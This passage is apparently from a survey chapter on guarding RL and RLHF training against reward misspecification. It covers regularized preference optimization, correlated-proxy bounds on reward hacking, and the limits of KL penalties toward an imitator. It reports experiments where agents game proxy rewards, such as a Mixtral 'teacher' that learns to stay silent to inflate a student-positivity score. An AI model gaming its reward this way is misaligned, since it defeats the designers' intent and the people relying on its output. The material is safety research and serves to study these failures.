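$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(E_\pi[r]-E_{\rm base}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\Big)+L(r)\Big\}$$

L(r) measures how badly a reward r fits people's comparisons. Huang and colleagues discard a reward if its fit falls outside their tolerance, but here the adversary can still choose it and receives a larger penalty for a worse fit. The base policy, such as the distribution of answers that people preferred, serves as a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The number η sets the weight the adversary gives to hurting the agent relative to fitting the data.

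Searching over all reward models for the worst one looks hopeless for a language model, but three steps turn it into ordinary training. First, under certain conditions the minimax theorem lets us swap the order, so that the adversary commits to a reward before the agent responds. Second, the agent's best response to r is already known:

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z_r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)}+\beta\ln Z_r$$

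where Z_r makes the probabilities add up to 1. Third, the best value of E_π[r] minus the KL penalty is β ln Z_r. Substituting this and the expression for r makes ln Z_r cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\ln Z_r-E_{\rm base}[r]=-\beta\,E_{\rm base}[\ln\pi_r(a)]+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which is small when the model gives high probability to the base policy's answers. L(r) becomes the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The game therefore reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus ηβ times the supervised fine-tuning loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues call this regularized preference optimization (RPO).

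In the mud and sand example, training on the adversary's chosen reward was unsafe because of ties between policies. The KL penalty also removes these ties, so the best response to that reward is itself the maxmin policy.

Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and the data contain one comparison, in which somebody preferred a to b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. The trained model could therefore give c half the time, although nobody said c was good. If we add the imitation loss for a, all the probability moves to a.

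Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any policy that the comparisons cover well by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among those the adversary can choose. The swap also needs a condition close to convexity, which a neural network of fixed size may not satisfy.

They tested RPO on two series of language models with about 7 billion parameters each:

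| | First series, DPO | First series, RPO | Second series, DPO | Second series, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins when GPT-4 compares the two | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 wins, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Every difference favours RPO, but most are small. The first row uses 150 prompts per series, so each win rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. During training, RPO also gave the preferred answers a notably higher probability than DPO did, as the theory predicts. These tests measure average quality as GPT-4 judges it, not how the models would do under the worst reward consistent with the comparisons.

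### How much a proxy can guarantee

The KL argument treats the reward model's errors as if an adversary chose them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead assume that the reward used in training, which they call a proxy, has a correlation of c with the true reward over the states and actions a reference policy visits. A designer might be able to estimate this correlation. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ without limit. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the agent with a lower true return than the reference policy.

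Let p be the agent's average proxy reward minus the reference's, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. The improvement in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac1c\Big(p-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=E_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\rm ref}(s,a)}-1\Big]$$

where μ_π and μ_ref are the two policies' occupancy measures, rescaled to add up to 1. To see why, write the proxy as c times the true reward plus an error that has no correlation with it. The error averages zero under the reference, and changing the policy can shift its average by at most √((1 − c²)χ²). If c is 0.8 and p is 1, the agent is sure to improve on the reference by 0.19 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking.

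This penalty measures the distance between the states and actions that the policies visit, whereas the usual penalty compares only their choices in each state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt. Over many steps they can differ greatly, because small differences in choices can compound, as a clone's small errors do. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin than the reference made similar choices to it, but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

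The table shows the true return in four of the five environments, with each method at its best penalty strength. For the chatbot, the "true" reward comes from a reward model that is larger and more reliable than the proxy.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
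| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference on every task. With the χ² penalty on visits, it closed 86% of the gap between the reference and the policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, the choice of penalty made little difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because their earlier actions affect what they face later.

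Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into a maxmin problem. They look for the policy that does best under the worst of all rewards with correlation c to the proxy. The worst case has an exact formula,

$$c\,p-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

which is never below Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. With c = 0.8 and p = 1, it gives 0.20 in place of 0.19 when χ² is 2, and 0.8 in place of 0.5 when χ² is 1. An agent can therefore train on this formula directly, without a separate search for the worst reward. If the agent goes somewhere the reference never went, the correlation sets no limit there and the worst case is infinitely bad.

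In the same five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies and similar true returns. We would expect the better worst-case returns, since they trained on the worst case. Their scores also exclude runs that reach states and actions the reference never visited, where the worst case has no limit, but they report separately how often this happens.

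A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Huang and colleagues do. It had the best worst-case return when the features were right, but did worse when the evaluation used features missing from training. The version without features hardly changed, so it gives up some performance in exchange for protection against an incomplete feature list. Liu, Sun and Zheng did not try the feature version on the chatbot, whose reward is a single score. Averaging several reward models for the chatbot improved only slightly on the reference. They also say that no principled method exists for choosing c, so the designer faces the same difficulty as in choosing ε.

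### When the reference is only a copy

All these penalties measure distance from a reference policy, which for a language model is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a careful operator would never press a certain button. An imitator that has no data from this situation is uncertain, so it gives pressing the button a probability of one in a thousand. This is a good imitator, since it is wrong only one time in a thousand. But an agent that always presses the button is only 6.9 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from the operator is infinite. In terms of the adversary, the penalty protects the agent only if the reward model overrates pressing by at most 6.9β. The χ² penalty would be larger,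 since √χ² is about 32 here, but it would still measure the distance from the imitator instead of the operator.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. Any explanation of how people behave can be altered by adding a rule to start maximising reward once a certain event has happened. If the event has never happened before, the altered explanation fits the data just as well as the original. If the rule takes 20 extra bits to write down, the altered explanation keeps at least 2^−20 of the original's weight. An agent that follows the rule therefore incurs a KL penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting.

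That limit doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. A designer could set a tighter limit on the divergence, but it would have to cover the agent's whole lifetime and would also restrict useful departures from the imitator.

They then looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Once the teacher had been silent a few times, Mixtral predicted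 more silence, so the agent used most of its 20 nats at the start. The student then stayed silent too, and its empty replies each scored a neutral 0.5.

GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified teacher's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowed, the agent was silent for at least as large a share of the time, although its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

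The experiment shows that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple, which is another step in the argument. The experiment also produced a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe, and the theorem is about an ideal imitator that is impossible to compute.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, based on the method Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every explanation of the demonstrations that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the operator would never press the button under one plausible explanation, pressing has probability zero and the KL penalty rules it out. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the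 remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. As long as the imitator keeps the true explanation, a policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person.

The idea is close to the maxmin approach, but it takes the worst case over explanations of behaviour instead of over rewards. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic.

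### What has run on large models

The KL penalty is the only one of these safeguards in general use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many other ways of restraining training appear in the research literature but are not carried over to the next generation of models. RPO has been tested on 7-billion-parameter models. The correlated-proxy methods have each been tested once on a chatbot, with a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and PG-BROIL was tested on simulated robots and simple games.

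None of these methods finds a language model's maxmin policy over all the rewards that fit a set of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues come closest with their Qwen test, but they did not train a model on the learned scores. Going further would require training a language model each time a candidate reward is tested, and imperfect training would cause the test to accept some rewards it should reject.
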